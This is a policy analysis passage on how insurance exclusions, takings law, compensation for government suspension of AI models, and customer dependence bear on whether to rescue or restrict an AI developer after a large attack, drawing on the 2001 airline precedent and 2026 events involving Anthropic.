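Insurance would pay for very little of the damage from a large attack. Munich Re, one of the world's largest reinsurers, sells cover of up to $50 million for errors by AI models, according to Hindustan Times' *AI runs into its next big obstacle*. That is a thousandth of $50 billion, and the policy might not cover a crime by a user. The head of Testudo, a British AI insurer, says the biggest developers would buy billions of dollars of cover if anyone sold it. Anthropic warns in its prospectus that a catastrophic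 incident could cause damages too large to insure, according to a Wall Street Journal report cited in International Business Times Australia's *Anthropic IPO Filing Warns of Uninsurable Catastrophic AI Incident*.

In late 2025 the insurers AIG, Great American and WR Berkley asked American regulators for permission to exclude AI risks from ordinary business policies, as The Decoder's *Major insurers seek to exclude AI-related risks from corporate policies* reports. Kevin Kalinich of the insurance broker Aon said the industry could handle one $400 million loss, but not thousands of simultaneous claims from a single developer's error. AIG said it had no immediate plans to use its exclusion, according to *The coverage gap*, a newsletter article.

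In January 2026 a company that writes standard policy wording for most American commercial insurers published optional AI exclusions. National Law Review's *The New AI Coverage Fight* explains that one of them removes cover for bodily injury and property damage arising from generative AI. Bloomberg Law's *What Anthropic’s IPO Reveals About AI and Insurance Exposures* cites a review that found 2,369 generative AI exclusions in insurers' regulatory filings across 49 states by mid-2026. That count doesn't measure how many customers have lost cover. The law firm Jones Day points out in *A-Eye” On Coverage* (2026) that many traditional policies still cover losses involving AI.

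The exclusions matter most for businesses that use AI. If an attacker hijacked a hospital's AI system and patients died, their families could sue the hospital, but its liability policy might no longer pay. Some specialised AI policies might not pay either, because they cover a model only when the customer uses it for its declared purpose.

This retreat is slower than the one in 2001, when insurers gave airlines seven days' notice. It is also less likely to stop the industry from operating, because airlines had to have war-risk cover to fly, while AI developers already run their models without enough insurance for a catastrophe. But Trout warns that if insurers suddenly excluded AI after a disaster, other businesses might have to stop work, as builders did when they could not buy terrorism cover.

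The richest developers could probably pay for an attack that costs $50 billion or less, so the evidence on ruin goes against rescuing them. These figures support a federal liability backstop, which some people in the industry already want, only for much larger losses. If the attack cost $600 billion, victims would need money arranged beforehand, which favours a trade that includes compulsory insurance or a shared pool. The case for a rescue would be stronger, even after a smaller attack, if there were evidence that a developer had already spent its cash or that its customers and lenders would leave within days.

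### Dependence: would a shutdown earn compensation?

The airlines could say that the government had stopped them from earning money. An AI developer could say the same if officials suspended its model after an attack. The US Constitution requires the government to pay for private property it takes for public use, but courts have been reluctant to apply this to temporary restrictions. In 2002 the Supreme Court held that a 32-month ban on building near Lake Tahoe did not automatically count as a taking.

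A case about the 2001 flight restrictions was even less encouraging for businesses. Air Pegasus, which ran a heliport in Washington, sued after the restrictions stopped its helicopter traffic. A federal appeals court rejected the claim in 2005 because the company had no property right to use the airspace. The airlines got their money because Congress chose to pay them. A developer owns its model, so it has a better argument than Air Pegasus had, but it would still have to show that the order took its property rather than just regulating its use.

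A developer's political claim to compensation would depend on why officials suspended its model. In 2001 the FAA grounded every airline, including those whose aircraft the hijackers did not use. An order against the one model that helped an attacker would look more like a recall of a dangerous product, and governments don't normally pay manufacturers for recalls. If officials suspended every frontier model while they investigated, the developers that had done nothing wrong would have a claim much like the claim of airlines that lost no planes.

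The June 2026 order against two of Anthropic's models shows how hard it would be to measure the loss. Anthropic's revenue averaged about $90 million a day in the first half of the year. If all of it had stopped during the 18-day order, the company would have lost about $1.6 billion. But its other models stayed available, according to the law firm Greenberg Traurig, so the real loss was probably much smaller.

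The government could also have argued that it caused only part of the loss, because its order did not cover Americans. Anthropic could have answered that it had to shut down completely because restricting access by nationality was too hard, which is the reason SiliconANGLE's *White House forces Anthropic to disable new frontier models* (2026) gives. That seems a fair reply, but the two sides would still have plenty to dispute.

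Compensation would be easier to justify if the order had been a mistake. Schonander and MacCarthy think the government acted arbitrarily against Anthropic. Officials had not published the order when Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* examined it, so outsiders could not easily check that claim. A law could guarantee payment if a court later found that officials had no good reason to suspend a model. That would protect developers from careless orders without compensating those whose products were dangerous.

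### Who would suffer if one developer failed?

The Pentagon's break with Anthropic is some evidence that large customers can replace a developer. Fortune (2026) reports that by mid-June 2026, about three months after the Pentagon stopped working with Anthropic, the department said it had moved at least two-thirds of its AI work off the company's models. That would leave up to a third still to move, and the true share may be higher, because the Pentagon wanted to show that it didn't need Anthropic. The department also promised to stop depending on a single provider.

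Other customers might find the change harder. More than 11,900 of them paid Anthropic at least $100,000 each in the year to September 2026, including over half of the Fortune 500. A firm that uses Claude to draft reports could switch to a rival quickly, whereas a hospital that had built a model into its patient records would have to test the replacement first, because a careless switch could hurt people. But a bankrupt developer might keep running while a court reorganised it, as United did, or it could sell its models to a competitor.

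Rivals would also need enough computing power to serve the extra customers. If Anthropic failed, its suppliers would have a lot of unused capacity that they could rent to those rivals. The suppliers might suffer more than the customers. Anthropic has agreed to spend at least $110 billion with Amazon by April 2036 and up to $120.5 billion with SpaceXAI by 2029. A supplier that had borrowed to build data centres for Anthropic might struggle to repay its lenders.

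Those contracts could hurt victims too. In an American bankruptcy, people with injury claims generally share whatever is left with suppliers and other creditors who have no collateral. Suppose a failed developer has $100 billion left and owes $50 billion to victims and $200 billion to suppliers. Everyone gets 40 cents on the dollar, so victims receive $20 billion, although the company had enough to pay them in full. Compulsory insurance would give victims a source of money that suppliers couldn't claim.

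If rivals keep operating, the evidence on dependence favours restriction, because a government could suspend or punish one developer without losing frontier AI. That conclusion would reverse if hospitals, banks or the armed forces could not switch models before going without one became unsafe. It would also reverse if damage to one company's reputation would drive lenders and customers away from all AI developers, as fear of flying hurt every airline in 2001. In either case, officials would have a good reason to keep the models running, although they could still make shareholders bear the loss.
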